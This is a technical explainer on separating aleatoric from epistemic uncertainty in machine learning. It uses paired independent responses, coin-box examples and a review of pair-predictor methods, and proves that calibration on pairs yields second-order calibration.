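# Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty with two independent responses per input

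## What are the two kinds of uncertainty, and why can one response per input not separate them?

A machine-learning model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, which remains however good the model becomes. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, which more information or a better model could remove. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) uses an image classifier to show why the two call for different remedies. A person or a better model may be able to name an object that is clearly visible but unfamiliar. Neither will help if something hides the object, so a new picture is needed.

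A predicted probability combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that reads an X-ray and predicts a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The model might predict 50% because the scan is ambiguous, or because the scan is clear but the model cannot tell which answer it shows. When each input comes with a single response, the data alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty, however much data there is. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, therefore proposed collecting two independent responses to each input and training a model to predict one with the help of the other.

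An input x is whatever the model receives, such as a scan or a prompt. A response y is one outcome for that input, such as a label, a number or a text. The same input can produce different responses, and the true response distribution p(y|x) gives the probability of each. Nobody observes p(y|x) directly, because a data set contains only samples from it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread of responses that would remain even if we knew p(y|x) exactly.

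A model may ignore much of the information in x. A group is a set of inputs that the model does not distinguish, so they all receive the same prediction. (Some papers call this a "level set" or "equivalence class".) The model is calibrated if its prediction for each group equals the average of the true response distributions in that group. A calibrated model can still be wrong about every input in a group, because its prediction only has to match the average. For paired responses, the relevant epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the true response distributions within a group.

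### Two boxes of coins

Two large boxes of coins can serve as an example. In the fair box, every coin lands heads half the time. In the mixed box, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 10% of the time. Each coin is an input, and each toss is a response. The model can't distinguish coins within a box, so each box forms one group.

The average chance of heads is 50% in both boxes, so a model that outputs 50% for every coin is calibrated for both. That is the best possible prediction for the fair box, but in the mixed box it differs from every coin's true probability of heads by 40 percentage points.

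The difference has a simple arithmetic. Count heads as 1 and tails as 0, and write p for a coin's true chance of heads. The variance of a toss from a box is then

Var(y) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) uses a split of this form, with the average of p(1 − p) as the aleatoric part and the variance of p as the epistemic part. The total is 0.25 for both boxes. In the fair box all of it is aleatoric, while in the mixed box 0.09 is aleatoric and 0.16 is epistemic.

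Suppose that someone draws coins from one of the boxes and tosses each coin only once. Any particular sequence of n results from the fair box has probability 1/2ⁿ. The same is true of the mixed box, because each toss uses a new coin, which has an overall 50% chance of landing heads. The two boxes therefore generate exactly the same distribution of data sets, so no statistical test or neural network of any size can tell them apart from any number of tosses.

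Tossing each coin twice changes this. A coin from the mixed box gives two heads with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it favours heads and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it favours tails, which averages to 0.41. The probabilities of the other combinations are calculated the same way.

| | Fair box | Mixed box |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on a single toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0.09 |
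| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Aleatoric part of the variance | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Epistemic part of the variance | 0 | 0.16 |

About 50 of a hundred coins from the fair box will give two matching tosses, compared with about 82 of a hundred from the mixed box. In the X-ray example of Ahdritz and colleagues, the second toss corresponds to a second doctor's independent opinion. The four combinations of two opinions occur equally often if the scans are all ambiguous, whereas the doctors never disagree if the scans are all clear. Some settings do not allow a second response. In their example, a patient's health outcome happens only once.

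Both tosses have to come from the same coin. If the second toss came from another coin in the box, the mixed box would also produce each combination a quarter of the time. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty therefore depends heavily on what counts as the same input, which is one of several points on which people who use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" disagree.

### A disputed distinction

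*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 essay from the ICLR blog track, lists nine schools of thought on the two terms and shows that some of them contradict each other. In its clearest example, a learner has ruled out every possibility except that a coin always lands heads or that it never does. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among the remaining candidates, the learner's is as large as it can be. If it means the number of remaining candidates, it is close to zero, since only two are left. If it means distance from the training data, the example does not determine whether it is high or low.

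The group definition measures epistemic uncertainty by how much p varies within the group. A box with equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins has the largest possible variance of p, 0.25, even for someone who filled the box and knows its contents exactly, because that person still doesn't know which kind of coin is in hand.

A second dispute concerns model bias, the error that remains because a model is too simple for its task, as when a model that can only fit straight lines is used on a curved relationship. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because more data will not remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model would. It is epistemic on the group definition, because a model that lumps together inputs with different true distributions has a spread within its groups, whatever the reason for the lumping. Epistemic uncertainty in this sense need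 not shrink as the data grow. It shrinks when the model learns to tell the coins apart, for example by a scratch on the ones that favour heads.

The definition of epistemic uncertainty used here also excludes error from a small sample, which many authors count as epistemic. Suppose a model has seen six tosses from the fair box and outputs 67%. Under these definitions, the model is miscalibrated, because its output is no longer the average over the group.

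Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only relative to a given x. The ICLR Blogposts essay considers a chatbot that can ask a follow-up question. Before it asks, the uncertainty about a missing detail looks irreducible because nothing in the conversation supplies that detail, yet asking would reduce it. If x is fixed as the conversation so far, this uncertainty is part of the spread in p(y|x) and is therefore aleatoric. Once the user answers, the input changes, and so does its true response distribution.

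*Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), written from a statistician's point of view, gives a further reason to doubt that the two kinds of uncertainty separate cleanly when responses are yes-or-no. For such responses a single number, p, fixes both the average and the variance, so leaving out a relevant feature changes both or neither. In the mixed box, for example, ignoring the kind of coin moves the predicted chance of heads from 90% or 10% to 50% and raises the apparent variance of a toss from 0.09 to 0.25. The paper's doubt seems right as a description of what single tosses can show.

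### General limits on single responses

The same problem arises beyond coins. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, asked whether an algorithm can put a confidence interval around P(Y=1|X), the true probability of a yes-or-no response, without assuming anything about the process that generated the data. A 90% interval must contain the true probability at least 90% of the time, on average over new inputs, whatever that process is. Barber then considered the case in which no input ever repeats.

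Barber proved that any interval that meets this standard must also contain the response itself (0 or 1) at least 90% of the time. For the fair box, half the responses are 0 and half are 1, so the interval must include both endpoints in at least 80% of cases, even though every true probability is exactly 0.5. Barber's formula gives a minimum expected length of 0.9 here. An algorithm could match that figure by ignoring the data and returning the whole interval from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval the tenth time. The formula does not depend on the sample size, so more data cannot lower the minimum.

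The reasoning behind the theorem generalizes the two-box example. If we replace each input's true probability, in any process, with a random one whose average is the original probability, single responses still have the same distribution. A guarantee that covers every process must therefore also cover the altered one. In the most extreme alteration, every coin has two heads or two tails, so the true probability equals the response.

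*Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) shows when this limit stops applying. Suppose a sample of n inputs is drawn from roughly M possible values. The width of an assumption-free interval may shrink to zero if M is much smaller than n², but it cannot if M is much larger. As in the birthday problem, a sample of n from M equally likely inputs contains about n²/(2M) matching pairs, so the threshold falls about where inputs begin to repeat. Collecting two responses per input guarantees these repeats, which would otherwise arise by chance when n is large enough relative to M.

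Networks learn sensible probabilities because they are trained with loss functions, such as log loss and squared error, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true probability p. Ideally, a similar loss would train networks to express epistemic uncertainty. The network would output a distribution Q over possible values of p, narrow where it had good grounds for its estimate and wide where it did not, and the loss would compare Q with the observed response.

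Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined the losses proposed for this purpose. The simplest one averages an ordinary loss over the values of p in Q. But with log loss or squared error, the network always does at least as well by putting all its weight on the mean of Q. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best output is complete certainty that p = 0.7, and the certainty would be just as complete after a single toss.

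The usual fix adds a penalty for departing from a flat distribution. Bengs and colleagues proved that too small a penalty leaves the false certainty in place, and that too large a penalty keeps the output from settling on the true value even with unlimited data. They simulated a fair coin and measured the spread of the best Q on a scale from 0 (certainty) to about 10 (completely flat). With a penalty weight of 0.00001, the spread was 0 at every sample size from 10 to 100,000. With a weight of 10, it was 9.96 after ten tosses and still 4.87 after 100,000. A heavily biased coin gave nearly the same figure at 100,000 tosses. The theorems do not rule out penalties between the two ranges, but the spread in the simulation depended largely on the chosen weight.

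In a later paper, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, put the question for losses in general and concluded that there seems to be no loss that gives the right incentive. Their theorems attach conditions to the loss. The core of the matter needs none. Let B be the correct distribution over p for a coin, with mean m. The expected loss of an output Q is

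m × L(Q, heads) + (1 − m) × L(Q, tails).

This expression depends on B only through its mean, m. For the fair box, B puts all its weight on 0.5, and for the mixed box, it splits its weight evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, so m is 0.5 in both cases. Each Q therefore has the same expected loss for both boxes, and any output that is best for one is also best for the other. At best, the right output and the wrong one have the same expected loss.

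Bengs and colleagues attribute this to the loss comparing a distribution over probabilities with a single outcome, skipping the probabilities in between. They say a proper comparison would need observed probabilities, which cannot exist even in principle because each input has one fixed distribution. They conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty must be Bayesian and start from a prior. That conclusion is persuasive for a single coin considered alone, but too strong for a group of coins, where p varies from one coin to the next. The expected value of a loss that compares Q with two tosses of the same coin can depend on the average of p² as well as the average of p. The average of p² is 0.25 in the fair box and 0.41 in the mixed one.

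### How existing methods get round the limit

The standard methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty nonetheless train on one response per input, which they can do because they make assumptions. The mildest is that similar inputs have similar response distributions, so single responses to several similar inputs can stand in for repeated responses to one input. Almost all machine learning relies on something like this assumption, and it is often reasonable. The methods differ in what else they assume.

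An ensemble is a collection of separately trained copies of a model. The benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses ten copies, which differ in their random starting weights and in the order of their training data. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the ten. To split its uncertainty, most researchers use entropy, a measure of spread that equals one bit for a fair coin:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement.

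The average entropy estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement estimates epistemic uncertainty. If half the members output 90% and half output 10%, the total uncertainty is one bit, of which 0.47 is aleatoric and 0.53 is epistemic. Those would be the right figures for the mixed box.

But an ensemble trained on single tosses from the mixed box will not produce them. Half of the tosses are heads and nothing in the data distinguishes the coins, so with enough data every member predicts 50%. Because the members agree, the disagreement is zero and the formula assigns the entire bit to chance. The method assumes that separately trained models will make different predictions wherever they lack information, but here they all lack the same information and make the same prediction.

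A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior distribution over its weights and updates it on the data. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty is how much predictions still vary across the plausible weights. Exact updating is impractical for large networks, so practitioners approximate it, for instance by randomly switching off parts of the network and measuring how much the prediction changes. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the guarantees for Bayesian methods typically assume the model can represent the true p(y|x), which is often impossible to check in practice. An evidential network directly outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities, so it doesn't need multiple copies. It is trained with losses of the kind that Bengs and colleagues criticised.

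Johnson and colleagues show that epistemic estimates can be wrong when the assumptions fail. They gave several methods a large sample of yes-or-no responses to inputs on a line, where the true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. An ensemble and a Gaussian process (a Bayesian method that assumes a certain smoothness) both gave low epistemic estimates in a region where their predictions were wrong. But an evidential network gave a high estimate in a region it had fitted well.

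Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show a similar failure when the responses are numbers. Their test function has rapid wiggles and almost no noise on the left, and a gentle slope with heavy noise on the right. An ensemble smoothed over the wiggles, and its members' noise estimates absorbed the resulting systematic error. On the left, the ensemble therefore showed high aleatoric and low epistemic uncertainty, when the reverse was true. Regularisation, the routine pressure towards simpler solutions during training, was enough to cause this, even in networks complex enough to fit the function.

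### Do the two estimates at least differ from each other?

We can check whether a method's two estimates carry different information without knowing the true values. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh ran the first large comparison in 2024, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. Twelve of their nineteen methods produced distributions over probabilities that the entropy formula could split. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. A value of 1 would mean that both estimates put the images in the same order. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet and models learn them less well, but they estimated that this part was at most 0.45.

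Later work has qualified the earlier finding but not overturned it. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) still found a high correlation, 0.91, for a Bayesian network, while *HybridFlow* (2025) gives correlations of about 0.15 and 0.17 for a new method that predicts numbers. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* cites a 2025 result by Tomov and colleagues, in which existing estimators fell to near-random performance once the data contained appreciable aleatoric uncertainty.

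De Jong and colleagues object to the correlation test because good estimates of the two uncertainties will rise and fall together whenever the true quantities do. They instead change one kind of uncertainty and check whether the estimate of the other stays the same. Cutting the training set should raise only epistemic uncertainty, and shuffling labels should raise only aleatoric uncertainty. For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed this test and the aleatoric estimate failed. The test is fairer, but it checks only how the estimates respond to a change, not whether they are the right size.

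Part of the entanglement comes from arithmetic. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) show that a finite ensemble cannot produce certain combinations of the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, whatever its members predict. The excluded combinations have a low aleatoric estimate, below log(2)/N for N members. For very confident predictions, this limit forces the aleatoric estimate above the epistemic one. Larger networks tend to be more confident, and in the experiments the epistemic share of the total fell to about 20% for the largest ones. Adding ensemble members raised it again.

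Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They kept the inputs of 13 real data sets and generated the responses themselves, so they knew the right answers. Across their tasks, true aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of plausible functions themselves had a correlation of 0.42. A plain ensemble's estimates were slightly less entangled than these true values, and estimates in general exceeded the true entanglement by less than the 2024 figures had suggested. The tasks all involved predicting numbers, so the result may not hold for labels. Low entanglement also did not imply accuracy. Across 17 methods, the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the true target ranged from 0.16 to 0.69. Every method tracked the spread of plausible functions better than it tracked a target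 that also counted the predictor's own systematic error, such as the error an ensemble makes when it settles on 50% for every coin in the mixed box.

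## How does a model learn to predict one response from another?

Johnson and colleagues keep an ordinary network and change its training data. A single network learns to predict both responses to an input, y1 and y2, and can use y1 when predicting y2.

Johnson and colleagues compare the model to an unscrupulous student who peeks at someone else's answer, and they call its use of y1 "cheating". Peeking helps only a student who doesn't know the answer, so the amount it helps indicates how much the student didn't know. When a question has several acceptable answers, knowing the answer means knowing the probability of each. For example, someone who knows that a coin is fair will give the next toss a 50% chance of heads whatever the last toss was.

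### The training procedure

The method has four steps.

1. Collect triples (x, y1, y2), in which y1 and y2 are independent draws from the true response distribution p(y|x). For image labels, two randomly chosen people can each label the same image.
2. Train a network to predict the pair. The loss on each triple is −log p̂(y1, y2|x), where p̂ is the network's prediction and p the true probability. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the joint log-likelihood of the pairs.
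3. Factor the prediction as p̂(y1, y2|x) = p̂(y1|x) × p̂(y2|y1, x).
4. For a new input, read off p̂(y|x), the network's ordinary prediction for a response y. Then read off p̂(y|y, x), the probability it gives to y after y has already appeared as the first response. The change between them shows how much the network relies on the clue.

Only training requires real pairs of responses. For a new input, the network can use its own answer as y1. The weights stay fixed at this stage, and y1 is just extra input.

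For the mixed box, a well-trained network gives the first toss a 50% chance of heads. If that toss lands heads, the coin is 90% likely to be one that favours heads, so the chance of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The network only has to learn that 82% of the pairs that begin with heads also end with heads. It doesn't need to do this calculation or be told that the box contains two kinds of coin. For the fair box, the chance of heads on the second toss is 50% whether or not the network is given the result of the first.

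### Output layers for labels and texts

With yes-or-no responses, the network has to predict the probabilities of four combinations. Johnson and colleagues show that a calibrated prediction of all four depends on only two numbers: the probability μ of a "yes" and the correlation ρ between the two responses. We can think of y2 as a copy of y1 with probability ρ and a fresh draw otherwise. In the mixed box, μ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.64, so the chance of two heads is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.41, which is the correct value. The network therefore needs only two outputs, each constrained to lie between 0 and 1.

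For a classifier with ten classes, the network outputs a 10 × 10 table with a cell for each pair of labels. The table must be symmetric because the two draws are independent, so "cat, dog" is as likely as "dog, cat". Johnson and colleagues guarantee this by adding the table of raw scores to its transpose. They then apply a softmax, which turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1 over the whole table. The total of a row is p̂(y1|x), and a cell divided by its row total is p̂(y2|y1, x). The network does not take y1 as an input, because the table covers every possible y1. In their main image data set, each image had at least 50 labels from different people, and they drew two of these at random at each training step.

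A calibrated table is also positive semidefinite, a property that is harder to build in. It means that if we assign any number, positive or negative, to each class and multiply the numbers for y1 and y2, the average product can't be negative. This is true of a calibrated table because the expected product for each input is the square of the expected number, so the average over a group of inputs can't be negative. Johnson and colleagues know of no simple way to guarantee this property by design, and networks that overfitted sometimes produced negative variance estimates. They therefore added a training penalty for negative eigenvalues, which a positive semidefinite table doesn't have.

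A table with a cell for every pair of possible texts would be far too large, but a language model can process the prompt, y1 and y2 as one sequence. It predicts each word from the words before it, so it predicts y1 from the prompt alone and y2 from the prompt and y1. The usual training loss therefore already includes both factors. Johnson and colleagues computed the loss only on the responses and padded each response to a constant length so that y2 always began at the same position. Without padding, y2's position varies, which can make y2 harder to predict than y1 and add noise to the comparison. This design does not guarantee that the predictions are symmetric or positive semidefinite.

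To score a response, Johnson and colleagues write it twice after the prompt and compare the probabilities of the two copies. They tried this with a small model trained on statements about the digits of π, in which early digits came up more often than later ones. The model had not learned digit 2,506 and, when asked about it, gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8% as a first response and 3.2% as a repetition. It had learned digit 236, and the probability of "That's eight" barely changed, from 5.7% to 5.5%. All these probabilities are low partly because the same fact can be worded in many ways, so for text responses the researchers use the confidence ratio, which divides the first probability by the second.

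### Why the loss favours using the first response

The training loss contains no term for epistemic uncertainty. The network uses y1 because doing so lowers an ordinary prediction loss. Log loss is strictly proper, meaning the true distribution has a better expected score than any other prediction (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*).

*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a formula for the value of extra information under such a loss. Let A be the best prediction of y2 for a group, and let B be the best prediction for the same group once y1 is also available. Then

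expected loss of A = expected loss of B + average divergence between A and B.

The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only if they are the same. Therefore, seeing y1 lowers the best possible loss exactly when it changes the best prediction.

It remains to show when the best prediction changes. Within a group, the best probability for y2 after seeing y1 is

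average of p(y1|x) p(y2|x) ÷ average of p(y1|x).

If every input in the group has the same true distribution, p(y1|x) is a constant that cancels, so y1 doesn't help predict y2. If the distributions differ, p(y|x) varies across the group for at least one response y. The average of its square then exceeds the square of its average by its variance, so y is more likely to appear as y2 once it has appeared as y1.

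The two boxes show the size of the incentive. Without the first toss as a clue, the best expected log loss on the second is 1 bit in either box. In the mixed box, seeing the first toss lowers that loss to 0.68 bits. In the fair box, seeing the first toss doesn't lower the loss, and a network that moved its prediction to 82% anyway would raise its loss to 1.38 bits.

The reduction in loss understates the epistemic variance, because one toss gives only partial information about the coin. Seeing one toss from the mixed box lowers the expected squared error on the next by about 0.10, from 0.25 to about 0.15. Knowing the coin's true probability would lower it by 0.16, to 0.09, and that 0.16 is the full epistemic variance. The pair covariance equals the full 0.16.

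### Calibration on pairs is second-order calibration

The pair covariance of two responses a and b is the predicted joint probability minus the product of the separate predictions:

C(a, b) = p̂(a, b|x) − p̂(a|x) p̂(b|x).

If the network's predictions for y1 and y2 were independent, C would be zero for every pair. A model is second-order calibrated if, for each group of inputs, it correctly predicts the average and covariance of the true response probabilities across the group. The covariance of p(a|x) with itself is the epistemic variance for response a.

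Johnson and colleagues summarise their central theorem as an equivalence between being good at cheating and being second-order calibrated. If a pair predictor is calibrated on pairs, then its single-response prediction p̂(a|x) and its pair covariance C are second-order calibrated. Conversely, any second-order calibrated prediction and covariance correspond to exactly one calibrated pair predictor.

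The proof is short. In the steps below, "average" means the average over the inputs in a group.

1. Calibration on pairs means that p̂(a, b|x) is the average true probability that y1 = a and y2 = b.
2. The responses are independent for each input, so that true probability is p(a|x) p(b|x). Hence p̂(a, b|x) = average of p(a|x) p(b|x).
3. Add this up over every possible b. The probabilities p(b|x) sum to 1 for each input, which leaves p̂(a|x) = average of p(a|x). The single-response predictions are therefore calibrated too.
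4. Substitute both results into the definition of C:

C(a, b) = average of p(a|x) p(b|x) − (average of p(a|x)) × (average of p(b|x)).

The right-hand side is the definition of the covariance of p(a|x) and p(b|x) within the group, which proves the first half.

Conversely, given the correct averages m(a) and covariances S(a, b), we can define p̂(a, b|x) = S(a, b) + m(a) m(b). By the same identity, this equals the average of p(a|x) p(b|x), which is the average true probability of the pair, so the pair predictor is calibrated. This construction adds back the product that the other subtracts, so the two are inverses and the correspondence is one to one.

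The proof makes no assumption about how p(y|x) varies with x or about the type of network. Step 2 does require the two responses to be independent given the input. If they were correlated, C would include that correlation as well.

The calculation for the coins uses only the frequencies of pairs:

| | Fair box | Mixed box |
|---|---|---|
| p̂(heads, heads) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| p̂(heads) × p̂(heads) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
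| Epistemic variance, C(heads, heads) | 0 | 0.16 |
| p̂(heads, tails) | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| p̂(heads) × p̂(tails) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C(heads, tails) | 0 | −0.16 |

These variances match the ones calculated earlier from the contents of the boxes, although the network was never given a coin's true probability. The negative entry arises because a coin with a higher chance of heads has a lower chance of tails. The two probabilities from step 4 of the training procedure also give the variance, because C(y, y) = p̂(y|x) × (p̂(y|y, x) − p̂(y|x)). For heads in the mixed box, this is 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16. A language model can use this formula without listing every possible text.

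The epistemic variance is also the average squared error of the predicted probability, because the prediction is the group's mean. Every coin in the mixed box has a true probability 0.4 away from the prediction, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. Johnson and colleagues convert the variance into an interval using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean. If the epistemic variance for heads is 0.0005, at least 95% of the coins in the group have a true probability within 10 percentage points of the prediction. For the mixed box, the formula gives a correct but uninformative interval, wider than the range from 0 to 1.

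The theorem requires the joint prediction to be calibrated, with the same groups throughout. Calibrating p̂(y1|x) and p̂(y2|y1, x) separately is not enough. For example, a network might recognise each kind of coin when it predicts the first toss, but ignore the coin and use only y1 when it predicts the second. It gives a heads-favouring coin a 90% chance of heads on the first toss, and an 82% chance on the second if the first was heads. Both predictions are calibrated for their own groups, but the formula gives a variance of 0.9 × (0.82 − 0.9) = −0.072, which is impossible because a variance can't be negative.

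### Does training produce a calibrated pair predictor?

The theorem reduces a question about unobservable probabilities to one about observable pairs of responses. The impossibility arguments of Bengs and colleagues concern losses that compare a distribution over probabilities with a single outcome. A pair predictor's loss instead compares a predicted pair with a real one, and the predictor never outputs a distribution over probabilities. Ahdritz and colleagues make the same reduction for any number k of independent responses by treating each set of k responses as one label, which makes calibration on them essentially ordinary calibration. Methods that improve the calibration of ordinary classifiers can therefore improve pair predictors too.

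Minimising a proper loss does not automatically produce calibration, though. The true probabilities give the lowest possible loss, but a real network can represent only some functions and may not find the best of those. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) assume only that no gradual adjustment of the network's outputs after training would reduce the loss by much. They prove that a network meeting this condition is close to calibrated, by a measure that tolerates small shifts in its predictions, and that the converse also holds. They consider it plausible that well-trained deep networks meet the condition.

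The condition is harder to meet for pairs because the possible adjustments act on the whole joint prediction. It seems reasonable to expect a model to meet it for the four possible outcomes of two coin tosses, but less reasonable for pairs of texts. Johnson and colleagues attribute some odd results from their language model to the difficulty of making calibrated predictions about all pairs of sequences.

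If a network has not learned to use y1, its prediction does not change when it sees y1, so its epistemic variance is zero everywhere. For the mixed box, such a network is miscalibrated, since it gives two heads a probability of 25% when they occur 41% of the time, but its zero variance could easily be mistaken for knowledge that the coin is fair. A small change in prediction after seeing y1 is evidence of knowledge only if the network has learned to use y1 where it helps.

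The training loss alone can't show whether a model has learned to predict one response from the other. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows that a strictly proper score can improve through either reliability, which is calibration, or resolution, which is how well the forecasts separate cases with different outcomes. Suppose the network learns to detect a scratch on the coins that favour heads. It now predicts 90% or 10% for the first toss, y1 no longer helps it predict the second, and the best expected loss on a pair falls from 1.68 bits to 0.94. The epistemic variance correctly falls from 0.16 to zero. But this improvement comes from resolution, because the network was already calibrated. A lower loss therefore does not prove that the variance estimates are right.

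### Responses that are numbers

In *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?*, Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues (2025) extend the method to regression, where each response is a real number. Paired data are often available in the experimental sciences, where repeated measurements are routine. For one of their data sets, they measured the forces on a model wing 1,000 times a second for ten seconds in each flow condition. They drew 250 of the readings at random as y1 and another 250 as y2, treating them as independent.

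A table of all pairs of real numbers would need infinitely many cells, so Foglia and colleagues use the ordinary covariance between the two predicted responses. For a calibrated model, the variance of a single predicted response splits as it does for a coin toss: the aleatoric part is the average of the true variances, and the epistemic part is the variance of the true means within the group. They prove that the covariance of the two predicted responses equals the epistemic part alone:

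Cov(y1, y2) = variance of the true means.

The proof uses the same steps as the one for labels. Let m(x) be the true mean response to x. The covariance of y1 and y2 is the expected value of y1 × y2 minus the product of their expected values. For any one input, y1 and y2 are independent, so the expected value of y1 × y2 is m(x)². Over the group, the covariance is therefore the average of m(x)² minus the square of the average of m(x), which is the variance of m(x). The noise adds nothing to the covariance because the errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

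Suppose a model can't distinguish 8 kg parcels from 12 kg parcels, half the parcels are of each kind, and the scale's errors have a variance of 1. A single reading has a variance of 5, and two readings of the same parcel have a covariance of 4, so the epistemic part is 4 and the aleatoric part is the remaining 1. For coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, the true mean is the chance of heads, so the covariance is 0 for the fair box and 0.16 for the mixed one, as before.

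This covariance reduces the full pair covariance to one number, which loses some information. If two inputs have the same true mean but different amounts of noise, their response distributions differ, yet the covariance is zero. A pair predictor could still learn to widen its second prediction after an extreme first response, but the covariance would still be zero, so the regression estimate covers only uncertainty about the mean.

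For training, Foglia and colleagues use a loss with two terms:

loss = −log p̂(y1|x) − log p̂(y2|y1, x).

The same network supplies both terms. It receives only x for the first term, and x together with the true y1 for the second, so it needs an optional input for y1. When y1 is absent, the researchers either fill this input with an uninformative constant or disconnect it by setting its weights to zero. For both terms, the network outputs the mean and variance of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, although the method allows other families. A network could instead output the covariance directly, but the researchers consider this less practical, especially when the distributions are not Gaussian.

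To estimate the covariance for a new input, they draw M answers from the network's first prediction and feed each one back as y1. If μ̂(x) is the predicted mean without feedback and μ̂(x|y) is the predicted mean after the answer y, then

Cov(y1, y2) ≈ average of y × μ̂(x|y) over the M sampled answers − μ̂(x)².

In the mixed box, half the sampled answers are heads, which contribute 1 × 0.82 each, and half are tails, which contribute zero. The average approaches 0.41 as M grows, and subtracting 0.5² leaves 0.16. The M feedback runs don't depend on one another, so they can run in parallel.

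Choosing a distribution family introduces an error that classifiers avoid, since a softmax can represent any distribution over a finite set of labels. Foglia and colleagues show that their theorem requires only the predicted means, variances and covariance to be calibrated, so the shape of the distribution need not be right. But the shape matters for the feedback estimate, which samples its answers from the predicted distribution. Readings of the parcels cluster around 8 kg and 12 kg, whereas a Gaussian with the same mean and variance peaks at 10 kg. Even if the network predicted every mean and variance perfectly, both before and after feedback, sampling from that Gaussian would give a covariance of about 3.5 instead of 4.

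## Why is the noise that remains after seeing one response mainly aleatoric?

Conditioning on y1 usually leaves some uncertainty in a pair predictor's prediction of y2. For a coin from the mixed box, one head raises the predicted chance of a second head to only 82%. Johnson and colleagues describe y1 as roughly "explaining away" the epistemic uncertainty and call the remaining noise "likely aleatoric". The argument behind this remark has four steps.

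1. Someone who knew p(y|x) would gain nothing from y1, because y1 and y2 are independent draws from it. Seeing y1 therefore cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty.
2. A model that knows only the group can still gain from y1. Since y1 has no influence on y2, the whole gain must come from what y1 reveals about p(y|x).
3. The uncertainty that remains is therefore the aleatoric uncertainty plus whatever ignorance about p(y|x) a single response leaves.
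4. That leftover ignorance is usually smaller than the noise.

The last step is about amounts rather than logic, so it holds in most cases but not all.

Johnson and colleagues saw this division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in their model of statements about the digits of π. When they repeated a statement about a digit the model had not learned, the words that stated the fact usually became more probable in the second copy. The probability of opening words such as "Sure, it's" barely changed, because they are a random choice of style unrelated to the digit.

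"Aleatoric" here covers everything that varies independently from one respondent to the next. Suppose two doctors chosen at random differ in how cautious they are. The difference counts as aleatoric, even though someone who knew both doctors could explain it, because one doctor's caution does not help predict the other's opinion.

### Accounting for the mixed box

The table shows how much uncertainty about the next toss remains, on average, for a model that makes the best use of the tosses it has seen.

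| Tosses seen | Variance | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2500 | 0.09 | 0.1600 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.1476 | 0.09 | 0.0576 | 0.680 |
| 2 | 0.1251 | 0.09 | 0.0351 | 0.589 |
| 5 | 0.0950 | 0.09 | 0.0050 | 0.487 |
| No limit | 0.0900 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.469 |

The first toss removes 64% of the epistemic variance and none of the aleatoric variance, so the aleatoric share of the total rises from 36% to 61%. Measured in entropy, the share rises from 47% to 69%. After the toss, 0.680 bits of uncertainty remain, and 0.469 of those bits would remain even for someone who knew the coin's bias.

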